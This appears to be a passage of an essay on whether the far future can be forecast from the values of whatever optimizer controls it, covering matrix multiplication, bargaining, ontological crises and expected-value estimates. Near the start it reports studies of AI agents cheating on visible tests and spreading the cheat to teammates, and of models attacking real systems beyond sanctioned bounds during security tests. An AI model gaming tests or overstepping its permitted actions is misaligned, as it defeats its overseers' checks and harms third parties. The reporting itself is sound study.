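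When many AIs work together, one discovery can change what all of them do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. The habit carried over to new problems, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. A forecaster therefore can't rely on what a typical member of an institution made up of many AIs would think of, because the institution's options include whatever its most inventive member finds and shares.

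People can also be wrong about which options are physically available. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) notes that Claude models and others have attacked real systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's September 2026 assessment, the testers had told the Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The testers had wrongly left the outside world out of F. Anthropic found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, so they were wrong about F too. When AISI simulated such tests, GPT-6 Astra went out of bounds more often than two earlier OpenAI models, which is another reason not to assume that one low cheating score applies to a developer's systems in general.

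### A clear goal with an unknown optimum

Experts in mathematics were wrong about the best achievable result on one problem even though the goal was completely clear, so their error can't be blamed on a badly written objective, as one might suspect in the cases above. The goal was to multiply two very large square tables of numbers, called matrices, in as few arithmetic steps as possible.

The textbook method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ steps. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81. The exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω, is the lowest power that any method can approach. It can't be less than 2, because the answer has n² entries that every method has to write down. Andreas Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, recounts how decades of work lowered the best known exponent to about 2.371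 by 2024, and notes that many researchers expected the true value to be 2. In October 2026 OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, and in November it proved that no method can do better.

Ignoring constant factors, multiplying two 10,000-by-10,000 matrices would take 100 million steps if ω were 2. It takes a billion with the true exponent, about 3 billion with the best exponent known in 2024, and a trillion with the textbook method.

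Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues expressing extreme confidence that ω was 2, which turned out to be wrong. He had doubted it, although he had no strong argument for a higher value, and he was even more surprised that anyone could prove one. *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, recounts what its author would have predicted after the October result: either someone would soon beat 2.25, or a long period without improvement would make 2.25 look optimal. A proof that 2.25 was optimal "never occurred" to him.

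The proof of the limit uses a kind of network that checks whether all the words in a list are different. Few people trying to guess ω would have thought to study lists of words. The proof shows that a faster method would let someone keep shrinking the network until it was smaller than another theorem allows.

The November theorem is stronger than an earlier result by Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, who showed that 9/4 was the best that the October style of argument could achieve. Their result limited one known strategy, and a new strategy might have avoided that limit. The November theorem covers every method that consists of arithmetic operations, including methods nobody has invented, and it is hard to see what else could give a forecaster confidence about strategies they can't list. The theorem would not cover a device that found the answer by some other physical process.

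In 2024 a forecaster could have said correctly, and with complete confidence, that ω lay between 2 and 2.371, but those who went further and picked 2 were wrong. A similar range for the future would be much less informative, because ω is a single number, while a possible world has countless features that matter to someone.

### Alien civilizations

Other agents can restrict F as firmly as mathematics does. In arguing for lasting dominance, Forethought makes an exception for alien civilizations, which might already be more powerful than the dominant power at first contact. Hanson argues in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that a power which dominated Earth would still have to compete, in roughly a billion years, with "grabby" aliens, civilizations that expand and take over the space around them.

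If Hanson's estimate is right, aliens make no difference to a forecast for the next million years. In a trillion-year forecast, 99.9% of the period comes after the meeting with them. The forecaster would then need to know the aliens' values, their strength and how the two sides would deal with each other, and studying U would not help.

Competition might, however, make expansion and military preparation easier to forecast. Hanson distinguishes a single power imposing its values from competition making the fittest values the most common. A power that expects rivals has to claim territory early and defend it, almost regardless of its final goals. Even a constitution enforcer with no interest in other stars might settle them before someone else did. Although the prospect of aliens makes the content of the far future harder to predict, it makes expansion and military preparation somewhat more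 likely under any U.

### Bargains and threats

Several powers might also share control from the start, because value lock-in requires only that the powerful hold values from a small set. The future would then depend on how those powers dealt with each other. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that if only a narrow range of futures is close to the best, trade or compromise is the most likely way to reach one, though only under the right conditions.

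A forecaster could predict some bargains without knowing either side's technology. Suppose the happiness maximizer and the constitution enforcer each control half of the available resources, and the constitution covers only people who live in the solar system. The maximizer wants energy and doesn't care where it comes from. The Sun is one of at least 100 billion stars in the galaxy, so the maximizer gives up almost nothing by leaving it to the enforcer in return for nearly everything else. This deal is predictable provided the enforcer could trust the maximizer to keep its word.

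Predicting the outcome is harder when both sides want the same things. Forethought describes how two moral views can agree on early improvements and later reach a point where pursuing a nearly ideal future on one view rules out the ideal future on the other. Two powers can divide galaxies between them, but they may be unable to compromise on a choice between those futures.

Even when the resources are divisible, each side's share depends on what would happen without a deal. In a standard economic model by John Nash, powers A and B choose the feasible world that maximizes

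(U_A − d_A) × (U_B − d_B)

U_A and U_B are what the deal is worth to each side, and d_A and d_B are what each would get if the talks failed. Suppose they are dividing 100 galaxies, each side cares only about how many it receives, and a war would leave each with 20. They split the galaxies equally. Now suppose A develops a weapon, so that a war would leave B with nothing and A still with 20. The solution now gives A 60 galaxies and B 40, even though A never fires the weapon.

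With a single optimizer, a forecaster needs to find only the best world in F according to U. When two powers bargain, worlds that neither wants also affect the outcome, because each can threaten to bring them about. The forecaster therefore also has to list the worst things each power could do to the other, and missing a weapon can distort the forecast as much as missing a way to produce happiness.

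A forecaster who knows U can tell what an AI would find threatening. The constitution enforcer, for instance, could be threatened with mass violations of the constitution. But two AIs with the same U may respond to threats differently. One might give in whenever doing so is less bad by its own U than the threatened harm, and so attract more threats. Another might have committed itself never to give in, which removes most of the reason to threaten it. If this second AI met a power committed to carrying out its threats, the result could be worse for both than any division of the galaxies. A forecaster who knew only the two utility functions couldn't tell whether to expect a peaceful division or a catastrophe.

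### Cooperation without contact

Evidential cooperation in large worlds is the idea that an AI might also compromise with agents it can never meet. If the universe is big enough, it probably contains many distant agents that reason much as the AI does. The AI's decision is then evidence about theirs. If it gives some weight to their values, it can expect that many of them are giving some weight to its values.

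Suppose our AI and one distant AI have different values, and each controls its own region. Each can use its region in a way that is worth 10 by its own values and nothing by the other's, or in a compromise way that is worth 7 to both. If both go their own way, each ends up with 10. If both compromise, each gets 7 from its own region and 7 from the other's, for a total of 14. Let p₁ be the probability that the distant AI compromises given that ours does, and p₀ the probability given that ours doesn't. The expected totals for our AI are:

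- compromise: 7 + 7p₁
- no compromise: 10 + 7p₀

Compromising is better if p₁ − p₀ is greater than 3/7, or about 0.43. So the AI needs to regard its own decision as fairly strong evidence about the other's.

An AI might reject this reasoning. Its decision can't affect the distant region, so an AI that counts only the effects of its actions will choose 10 over 7 in its own region. A utility function doesn't specify how its owner reasons, so here too two AIs with the same U could create very different worlds. The reasoning also matters only to an AI that cares about what happens in places it can't reach. A happiness maximizer that counts all happiness equally does care, but an enforcer concerned only with its own territory has nothing to gain.

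If the reasoning is sound, it weakens the link between values and outcomes. In its report on lock-in, Forethought says it "doesn't seem impossible" that all institutions with philosophical ambitions would eventually behave in very similar ways, perhaps because of something like evidential cooperation. Only institutions that refused to pursue certain philosophical questions could then stay different. Futures under different rulers would be more alike, so a forecaster would have less need to know which ruler had won.

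But the forecaster would need to know what the shared compromise favored. That depends on which values are common among agents in places nobody can observe, and on how much weight each gets. Someone who had confidently predicted a universe of tiny blissful minds might have to predict an unknown mixture instead. Evidential cooperation therefore narrows the differences between possible rulers, but it also makes the future under any one of them harder to describe.

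### Would technological maturity settle the matter?

Someone who defends forecasting from values can reply that most of this ignorance is temporary, because no new invention will add options to F once civilization reaches technological maturity. Forethought lists maturity among the conditions that might stabilize the world's values by default, because there would be no new technologies "shaking things up".

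Maturity would stop F from growing, but that doesn't help us work out now what F contains. The exponent of matrix multiplication was 9/4 throughout the decades when many researchers expected 2, and the fact that it was fixed didn't help them. People who live after maturity may know F well, but a forecaster today has to predict the results of discoveries that nobody has made. If the optimizer takes control before maturity, most of those discoveries will come too late to inform any decision about whether to let it take control.

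Maturity doesn't entirely determine F either. The worlds an optimizer can reach also depend on how much matter and energy it has left, which promises bind it, and who its neighbors are. If only one of two mature civilizations had met aliens, the two could have very different options despite knowing the same science.

The reply is more useful for comparing rulers with the same technology, resources and neighbors. A forecaster could reasonably predict that the happiness maximizer would produce more happiness than the constitution enforcer, without knowing how much either would produce.

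A forecaster can also make progress before maturity by narrowing F from both sides, as the mathematicians did with ω. Let c again be a score that the optimizer can certainly reach, here the highest U among worlds known to be feasible. Then V(w\*) must lie between the lowest and highest V among worlds with U of at least c that nobody has shown to be impossible.

In the example with three worlds, suppose people know that A is feasible but are unsure about B and C. Then c is 10, and V(w\*) could be anything from 1 to 800. If someone proves that C is impossible, the range becomes 10 to 800. If someone shows how to build C, c rises to 1,000,000 and only C remains, so V(w\*) is 1. Either discovery narrows the forecast, and AI systems are now making discoveries of both kinds in mathematics within weeks of each other. But the calculation works only because the example contains just three worlds.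 For the real future, the worlds that nobody has ruled out include an unknown number that nobody has described, so the forecaster can't work out the lowest and highest V.

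## Translating values when the picture of the world changes

We have assumed so far that U can be used to score any world the optimizer might find. But people state values in terms of the things they believe the world contains, such as atoms, persons and feelings. An agent's ontology is the set of things and properties it uses to describe the world, and discoveries can change it. After such a change, a forecaster who knows U exactly in the old terms still has to work out which worlds, described in the new terms, score higher under U.

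*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that has learned classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on how atoms move, so the agent's utility function does too. If the agent then replaces its classical physics with quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new model may not include them at all. The utility function assigns no numbers to the possible states in the new model, so the agent can't rank its plans. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

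Designers could avoid the crisis by defining U over the agent's inputs, such as a thermometer reading, because these stay the same whatever theory explains them. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, maximizes the numbers it receives from a reward channel. De Blanc rejects this approach because designers care about the room's temperature, and an agent that maximizes only the reading may tamper with the thermometer.

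### Fitting an old model to a new one

Let O₀ be the old ontology and O₁ the new one. De Blanc looks for a map, φ, that takes each state in O₁ to the state in O₀ that it most resembles. The new utility function is then

U₁ = U ∘ φ

To score a new state, the agent translates it into the old terms with φ and applies U to the result. If φ instead assigns probabilities to two old states that the new one could correspond to, the new state's utility is the average of theirs, weighted by those probabilities.

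De Blanc works this out for models with finitely many states. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a new state with certain probabilities, and the agent gets a sensor reading that depends on that state. The map between the two models has to depend on their structure, not on their states' labels. If the models have the same structure, the map should match them perfectly.

To find such a map, de Blanc adds a second one from O₀ back to O₁ and requires that each model be able to simulate the other. For example, the agent can translate a new state into the old model, use that model to predict what moving left would do, and translate the prediction back. The result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the sensor readings should also match. A program adjusts both maps to make the total mismatch, measured by KL divergence,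 as small as it can.

He tested this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four locations, can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations. The best map from ten runs of the program was:

| Location in the new model | Corresponding location in the old model |
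|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 with probability 0.503, 3 with probability 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The old utility function gives 1 to the right end and 0 everywhere else, so the new one does too. The agent walks to the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect.

The translation loses some information. If the agent translates the new middle location into the old model and back again, it gets the middle location only about 28% of the time and one of its neighbors nearly all the rest. This doesn't affect a goal at the end of the corridor, but it would matter if the goal were to stand at the old location 2. The new utility function would then give 1 to the new location 2 and about 0.5 to the middle, a location the agent's designers had never considered.

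### Why the corridor is an easy case

The agent's goal is at a place its sensors can recognize, and its sensors and actions don't change. A map that preserves sensor readings therefore preserves the goal. De Blanc leaves open what to do when an agent gets new sensors, or when its models are continuous or use steps of different lengths. He calls the method ad hoc and says the computation is not feasible for large ontologies.

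Even in the corridor, the program produced different maps in different runs, because it stops when no small adjustment improves the fit. De Blanc also mentions a rival reading of the goal, in which the agent should stand one step short of the right end because the corridor is longer than it thought. He finds this reading far-fetched, but he relies on intuition to reject it, and nobody has such firm intuitions about a civilization of digital minds.

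Adding the map to the simple model of an optimizer gives

w\* = argmax U(φ(w)), for w in F

A forecaster who knows U and F still needs to know the map φ. Past behavior may not reveal it, because two maps can agree on every case that has arisen and disagree about cases that new technology creates. De Blanc's criterion would help only if one of the maps preserved predictions better than the other and the AI used that criterion.

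### What counts as happiness

Suppose the designers of the happiness maximizer checked its judgments against thousands of people. One possible map counts a living brain in a certain condition as happy, while another counts anything that performs the same computations as that brain. Both maps give the same score to every person the designers could have checked, but they differ about a digital copy of a happy person's brain. The AI would fill space with living tissue under the first map and with computers under the second.

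More data might not settle the matter. *The Pointers Problem Distilled* points out that human values depend on things nobody can observe, such as another person's inner experience of happiness. A scientist can measure what a digital brain does and still not know whether it feels anything. The AI would need some rule for such cases, and that rule might be an accident of how it learned the word "happiness".

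The AI also has to decide whether U counts minds or distinct experiences. Until someone can copy a mind, no two happy minds are the same, so nobody needs to specify which one U counts. The invented example below compares two ways of using the same resources.

| Plan | Happiness of each mind | Total if every copy counts | Total if identical experiences count once |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million copies of one mind | 10 | 10 million | 10 |
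| 600,000 different minds | 9 | 5.4 million | 5.4 million |

An AI that counts every copy chooses the first plan, and an AI that counts identical experiences once chooses the second. Both AIs maximize total happiness and would have given the same answer about any population in history.

The question would arise even if nobody wanted copies for their own sake. If an institution runs a happy mind on three machines at once to guard against errors, there may be three happy minds or one. If every run counts, the backup machines add as much happiness as new minds would, and the AI has a reason to keep building them long after errors become negligible.

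Forecasters face the same problem with V, because they also formed their values in a world without copies. Someone who wants as many good lives as possible may never have asked whether running the same good life a second time adds anything. Forecasters can think about this question now, unlike the AI's map, but V has no definite value for either plan until they decide.

### Who counts as a citizen

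A constitution might give every citizen one vote and let two-thirds of the citizens dismiss the enforcer. Suppose there are 1,000 citizens, all digital minds, and one makes 2,000 copies of herself. If every copy is a citizen, she and her copies hold 2,001 of 3,000 votes, just over two-thirds, and can dismiss the enforcer on their own. If they share a single vote, then 2,001 minds, whose lives and opinions may soon be very different, have the political weight of one. Both rules give the same result for every election held before copying was possible.

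If two citizens merge into a single mind, the enforcer has to decide whether that mind gets one vote or two and, if one of them was in prison, whether to release the other. The enforcer may not even be able to count the population. Forethought suggests that the future could contain few discernible individuals and many computations that fall somewhere between a person and a tool like Google Maps.

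The idea of a free election may also assume that nobody chose what the voters want. MacAskill expects that most of the beings people create will be AIs, and that the makers of these AIs will be able to choose their preferences. In work published by Forethought, he argues that a dictator could therefore rule without repression, over a population designed to approve. An enforcer could find that elections in such a society satisfy every clause of the text it enforces.

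*The Specification Trap (2025)* argues that any fixed encoding of values will misfit the situations that an AI's own operation creates. In one familiar example, millions of people write with AI, and whether a person or a machine wrote a text becomes an ethical question. The people who encoded the AI's values may never have considered it. The paper distinguishes new ethical questions like this from a change in statistics, which developers can in principle detect and correct by retraining. The claim is too strong as applied to every fixed encoding, since the corridor agent's fixed goal survived its crisis. But the argument applies well to the constitution enforcer, which will govern with technologies that the constitution's drafters never saw.

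One might try to settle new cases by asking why the drafters wanted a rule. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx describes a similar task, the value generalization problem, in which an AI has to predict people's values from a limited sample because they care about much more than their actions can show. The drafters may have wanted equal votes so that nobody could dominate, which suggests that copies should share a vote. They may also have thought that everyone with interests of their own deserves a say, which suggests that each copy should have a vote. These reasons never conflicted before copying was possible, so the drafters may not have known which mattered more to them.

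### The pointers problem

De Blanc considers one agent that changes its own ontology. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, describes a related difficulty that arises between a person and an AI. People value things such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. In statistical terms these are latent variables, quantities in a person's model of the world that the person infers from what they see and hear but doesn't observe directly. The pointers problem is to specify what these variables correspond to in the real world, or in an AI's model of it.

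People can value things that don't exist. For example, a person might want ghosts to be happy, rather than just wanting to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI should do for this person. It can use the person's model of the world, which makes bad predictions, or a better model, in which ghosts don't exist.

The same problem arises when people are asked to judge outcomes. Wentworth imagines an AI that asks someone to rank pictures of possible worlds. Some of the worlds contain a genocide in an obscure country, which the person notices only when the pictures include news reports of mass graves. The AI may conclude that people want genocides to go unreported.

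A review published with the post proposes giving the agent a deliberately vague initial model and allowing it to consider only theories that come with a map back to that model. The agent could then always apply U, because it would never adopt a theory without a translation. The drawback is that U still refers to whatever was in the initial model. The review also does not settle what happens when two theories predict the same observations but translate differently, as with the two maps for happiness. The AI would avoid a crisis under this design, but a forecaster still would not know which map it will use.

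### Concepts that are sure to translate

Wentworth thinks that many concepts correspond to patterns in the world. Even an alien could notice that trees form a repeating pattern, and that examining one tree gives information about others. The natural abstraction hypothesis is that such patterns lead a wide variety of minds in the same environment to use roughly the same concepts. If the hypothesis is true, a change in an AI's ontology is less of a problem for forecasters, because the AI's new concepts will include something close to the old ones.

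Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved a theorem about when this has to happen. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, but explain them with different concepts. Alice wants to be sure that her concept is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knows the value of his could work out the value of hers. Wentworth and Lorell show that she can be sure exactly when her concept meets two conditions:

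- **Mediation:** once someone knows the value of the concept, learning more about one part tells them nothing more about the other.
- **Redundancy:** either part on its own is enough to work out the value of the concept.

Temperature is their standard example. In a gas at equilibrium, someone can measure any region and get the same temperature. Once they know it, they can learn almost nothing about the motion of molecules in one region from the motion in a distant one. Temperature is therefore information that the two regions share. If Bob's concept explains everything the regions have in common, it must contain the temperature, whatever he calls it. If Alice's concept fails the redundancy condition, Bob could use a complete description of one region as his concept, and she might not be able to recover hers from it.

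De Blanc's example of a goal threatened by a new picture of the world is one of the easiest to translate. Instead of looking for atoms, his agent could look for whatever in quantum physics explains why different regions of the gas give the same thermometer reading. This works as long as the gas is near equilibrium, since otherwise different regions can have different temperatures.

The theorem still holds approximately when its two conditions hold approximately, but it also assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions. In an online discussion of *Natural Latents*, a participant acknowledges that the theorems can fail when those predictions agree only approximately, although a related version doesn't have this weakness. Scientists often adopt a new theory because its predictions differ from the old one's, so this limitation matters for an AI that keeps learning.

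Wentworth and Lorell also stress that such concepts don't always exist. They don't discuss persons, but their redundancy condition can be applied to that concept. Today we can identify a person by their body, memories or history, and each method gives the same answer. After copying, a set of memories may belong to thousands of minds, each running on its own hardware. The methods no longer agree, so nothing guarantees that "person" has a single counterpart in the AI's new ontology. Happiness may have a similar problem. We can often estimate a human's happiness from what they say, how they act or what their brain is doing, but in a designed mind these signs could all disagree.

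### Do learned concepts converge?

Researchers can test part of the natural abstraction hypothesis by comparing AI models that were trained separately. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which says that as models become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared picture of reality, even when one model learns from images and another from text. In one test, they used 1,024 images with captions. For each image, they found the ten other images that the image model represented most similarly, then found the ten other captions that the language model represented most similarly to that image's caption, and measured how much the two lists overlapped.

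Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some other measures of similarity rise with model size even when the representations are unrelated. Larger models describe each item with more numbers, and they have more layers to search for the best match. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs of images and captions to measure the scores chance would produce. With the correction, the correlation between a language model's capability and its overall similarity to image models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one common measure. The correlation between capability and the overlap between neighbors stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models increasingly agree about which items are close to each other, but not about how close.

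*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this understates the agreement. The researchers connected all the items in each model with the shortest possible network of links. They found that the links also match more closely between more capable models, so the convergence extends beyond small neighborhoods. When they required the lengths of the links to match too, the agreement weakened, and under the strictest requirements it hardly grew with capability. Their findings on distances therefore agree with those of Gröger and colleagues.

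The shared structure may also be fairly coarse. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the neighbor test with up to 15 million items, and the overlap among the ten nearest neighbors fell from 13.5% to 0.8%, which is still far above chance. With only 1,024 items, a picture's nearest neighbors may be the few others in the same broad category. With millions, the image model can match a car to one in the same pose while the language model matches its caption to one about the same make. They also found that the trend toward greater agreement levels off in recent language models.

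Models that represent a question similarly may still process it differently. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave 800 reasoning problems to language models from eight families. Similarity between the models' internal states averaged 0.875 before the layer where a model's state first indicates whether it will answer correctly, and 0.274 after it. The first figure is weak evidence of shared concepts, because untrained models with random connections scored 0.864. The drop is more informative, since it suggests that the models diverge in what they do with a problem after representing it.

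These findings give a forecaster some reason to expect that an AI will have a concept of happiness that covers most of the same familiar cases as ours. They give much less reason to expect agreement about the concept's boundary, and an optimizer searching for the happy mind that takes the fewest resources to make will look near that boundary. Present models also learn mostly from pictures and text that humans made, which could explain why their concepts are similar.

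Similar structure does not settle what a concept refers to, as *The Concept of Representation in ML (2026)* argues. Two models might both place happiness close to smiling and far from grief, even though one represents a feeling and the other a pattern of behavior. If an optimizer were promoting happiness, which of these concepts it used could determine whether the minds it created felt anything.

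### Asking a stored mind

Perhaps the enforcer doesn't need a map in advance, because it can ask a stored mind about each hard case as it comes up. Forethought compares stored minds with the Bible, whose authors can no longer say what they would have thought about dilemmas that new technologies create. A stored mind could answer such questions, especially if it had already discussed many kinds of edge cases with the founders. The revived Madison and Hamilton in MacAskill's comparison could answer them too.

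This is a good way to reach decisions, and probably better than letting an AI apply whatever map it happened to learn. But it postpones the choice of φ until someone asks. Forecasters can know that Madison will decide whether copies can vote without knowing what he will decide, just as they can know a procedure of reflection without knowing its results.

They could ask the stored mind the question now, and its answer would be real evidence. But they can only ask about cases they can describe, and the answer might depend on how they explain those cases. Madison would first have to learn what a computer is and how one could run a mind. The explanation might begin with a voter who has lost control of her own copies, or with a tyrant who has manufactured an electorate. Forethought recognizes that a mind's judgments may depend on the order in which it hears arguments, and ten arguments can be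 ordered in more than three million ways.

Its remedy, consulting many copies that have received different briefings, could make a verdict stable without making it predictable. Suppose 55% of briefings lead a copy to conclude that copies may vote, and the institution takes a majority vote of 1,001 copies that judge independently. The majority would reach that conclusion about 99.9% of the time. But a forecaster who doesn't know whether the share of such briefings is 55% or 45% can't tell which answer the institution will get.

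The copies also have to be given the same question. If an enforcer governs many star systems, messages between them take years, and the meaning of a word like "citizen" might drift apart from one system to another. Forethought warns that separate interpreters might also acquire slightly different values and come into conflict. It suggests that a single central source should interpret the institution's goals where communication allows.

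Another danger arises if an optimizer searches for plans the stored mind will approve. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, a follow-up to Wentworth's post, points out that even a perfect model of human judgment would lead an AI to options that look good to humans but may not be good. Madison might approve a system of government because its designers had chosen, from millions of candidates, the one whose faults he was least likely to notice. A forecaster who trusted his judgment would be wrong about the outcome, even though the institution had preserved his mind perfectly.

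### Stopping the changes

An institution could instead prevent hard cases from arising. If the enforcer bans the copying of minds, it never has to decide how many votes a copied citizen gets. If it bans every technology that the constitution's drafters hadn't considered, the naive forecast of elections on schedule and familiar daily life becomes much more plausible, because the constitution's words still apply to the kinds of things they were written for.

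Banning philosophy alone accomplishes less. Forethought observes that a system of values that would prove incoherent on reflection could remain stable if nobody reflected on it. But if citizens can copy themselves, the enforcer needs a rule for counting votes, even if nobody may discuss what a person is. The ban keeps that rule in place, but a forecaster still has to find out what it is.

Halting technology would also come too late to avoid one of these questions, because the enforcer is itself a mind that people can copy, and its designers store several copies from the start. If the constitution protects "persons", someone has to decide whether it protects the enforcer, and whether replacing a drifted copy with the original amounts to killing someone. Forethought acknowledges that AI systems might matter morally and that resetting them could then be seriously wrong.

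The happiness maximizer has little reason to let its knowledge and technology stagnate. Better technology would let it produce more happiness, and without further research it would have to guess which systems are happy before committing a galaxy's resources to them. Its values therefore push it toward the discoveries that make it hardest to predict.

The enforcer could accept stagnation if its constitution doesn't require progress. Its future would then be predictable because it had ruled out nearly every change from the present, including improvements the constitution's drafters hadn't thought of. It might also lose most of that future, because the Sun will make Earth uninhabitable in a few billion years and an enforcer that had halted technology too early would have no way to leave.

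## Turning the forecast into an expected value

The future under an enforcer that bans nearly all change would be easy to predict but might be worth little. Conversely, a forecaster may be unable to describe the world an optimizer will create and still have a fair estimate of its value. Insurers can similarly set premiums without knowing which houses will burn down next year, because they know roughly how many will and what the average fire costs. But they get those estimates from records of millions of houses, and nobody has such records for civilizations under lasting control.

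### A two-stage estimate

The estimate needs three quantities. P(v) is the probability that a set of values v takes control, P(w | v) is the probability of each possible world w if it does, and V(w) is the worth of that world by the forecaster's own standard. Then

E[V] = Σ P(v) × E[V | v], where E[V | v] = Σ P(w | v) × V(w)

The sum on the left runs over sets of values, and the one on the right over worlds. E[V | v] is the conditional expected value, the average value of the future given that v is in control. P(w | v) must reflect the forecaster's uncertainty about what is feasible, how the optimizer will translate its values, and which of several equally good worlds it will pick.

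The numbers also need a scale. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* sets extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1, and values other futures by comparing them with gambles between those two. A future is worth 0.3 if getting it for certain is as good as a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction. The same method works with any two fixed points, and it extends to futures worse than extinction. If extinction is worth 0, a very good world +100 and a terrible one −150, then certain extinction is as good as a 60% chance of the very good world and a 40% chance of the terrible one.

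The table applies the formula to two sets of values, A and B. The figures are purely illustrative.

| Values in control | Possible worlds, with probabilities | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | +100 (0.5), 0 (0.3), −150 (0.2) | +20 |
| B | +50 (0.1), 0 (0.9) | +5 |

Moving one percentage point of probability from B to A would raise the expected value of the future by 0.01 × (20 − 5) = 0.15. The forecaster doesn't have to know which of A's worlds would come about. The gain would be the same if A could lead to a million different worlds instead of three, as long as their average value was still 20.

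But small errors in the probabilities can change which ruler is better. Each percentage point that moves from A's good world to its bad one lowers A's average by 2.5. When the bad world's probability reaches 0.26 and the good world's falls to 0.44, A's average is 5, the same as B's, and any further shift makes B the better ruler. Misjudging a world's worth can have the same effect. If the probabilities are right but the bad world is worth −225 rather than −150, A's average is again 5.

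A forecaster can estimate an expected value while unsure of the probabilities. If they think the bad world's probability is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.3, with the good world's probability falling to match, they can use 0.25. A's average is then 7.5, still higher than B's. Someone who can't say how likely each figure is may need ranges of probability instead. Unpredictability is therefore a problem for this kind of estimate when it prevents the forecaster from working out the averages or which is higher.

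### How much uncertainty the values remove

One might also ask how much better we could predict the future's worth if we learned which values would rule. A standard measure of uncertainty is variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The law of total variance divides it into two parts:

Var(V) = E[Var(V | v)] + Var(E[V | v])

The term E[Var(V | v)] is the uncertainty that remains, on average, after we learn the values, and Var(E[V | v]) is the average amount that learning them removes.

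Suppose A and B are equally likely to take control. The variance in the future's worth is 9,100 under A and 225 under B, so the average variance after learning the optimizer's values is 4,662.5. Before learning them, the variance is higher by 7.5² = 56.25, because the means under A and B, 20 and 5, each lie 7.5 from the overall mean of 12.5. Learning the values therefore removes, on average, 56.25 of the total 4,718.75, or about 1.2%. Someone who learned that A would rule would become more uncertain about the future's worth, because A's possible worlds differ so widely.

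Influencing which values rule can be worth a great effort even if learning them would remove only a low percentage of the variance in how good the future will be. If A guaranteed a world worth 20 and B guaranteed one worth 5, learning the values would remove all of the variance, yet moving a percentage point of probability from B to A would still gain 0.15.

### Persistent path-dependence

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill responds to the objection that the effects of our actions will "wash out" over long periods, making no predictable difference to the value of the far future. He says an effect escapes this objection if it is path-dependent (it could easily not have occurred if history had gone another way), is expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilization's lifetime, and predictably changes the expected value of the future.

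Most of the essay is about how changes could last. For example, star systems may be much easier to defend than to conquer, so whoever claims them first might keep them indefinitely. A government could also reach what MacAskill calls lock-in escape velocity by securing its power for only 10 years, using those years to secure the next 20, and using those to secure the next 40.

Whether such a government lasts forever depends on how quickly its risk of falling declines. Suppose it has a 5% chance of falling in the first period, and that chance halves in each later period. It then has about a 90% chance of never falling. If the chance stays at 5% in every period, the government will certainly fall eventually, even though the periods keep doubling in length, but it still has about a 36% chance of lasting ten million years.

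MacAskill thinks the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly because of things other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI. He doesn't derive this figure. By the law of total variance, it means that about a third of the variance in the future's value comes from how this century's events change the average. With A and B, learning the values would remove a third of the variance only if the two averages were about 97 points apart, instead of 15. The estimate therefore already assumes that events this century will strongly affect the future's expected value, so it can't be used as evidence that they will.

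One could object that MacAskill has shown how a change might last, but not that anyone can predict whether it would make the future better or worse. For example, if governments had to choose between auctioning star systems and giving them to whoever arrives first, their choice might determine who owns the galaxy forever. But it would affect the expected value of the future only if we had some idea how the different owners would use their stars.

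MacAskill replies partly with a comparison to AI takeover. People who want to prevent a takeover for the sake of the long-term future already believe that a civilization run by those AIs would be worse than one run by humans. He sees no strong reason why someone could justifiably hold that view but have no view about whether American or Chinese dominance would be better. The comparison shows that skeptics should treat the two cases consistently, but they could do that by having no view about AI takeover either.

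Estimating the value of preventing extinction also requires judging whether our civilization would be better than whatever replaced it. MacAskill thinks that if humans died out and most other mammals didn't, another species would probably rebuild civilization on Earth. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe at around 50%. If both chances were exactly 50%, our region would stay empty only a quarter of the time. If the replacements were also as good as us on average, preventing extinction would be worth 75% less than if nothing would replace us.

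He has a better argument about dictators. People who seize absolute power are more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic, and a dictatorship loses the benefits of trade between people with different moral views. So even if we can't predict what a particular dictator would do, we have a reason to expect worse outcomes on average under a dictator, though we can't tell from this argument how much worse.

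### Tarsney's model of persistence

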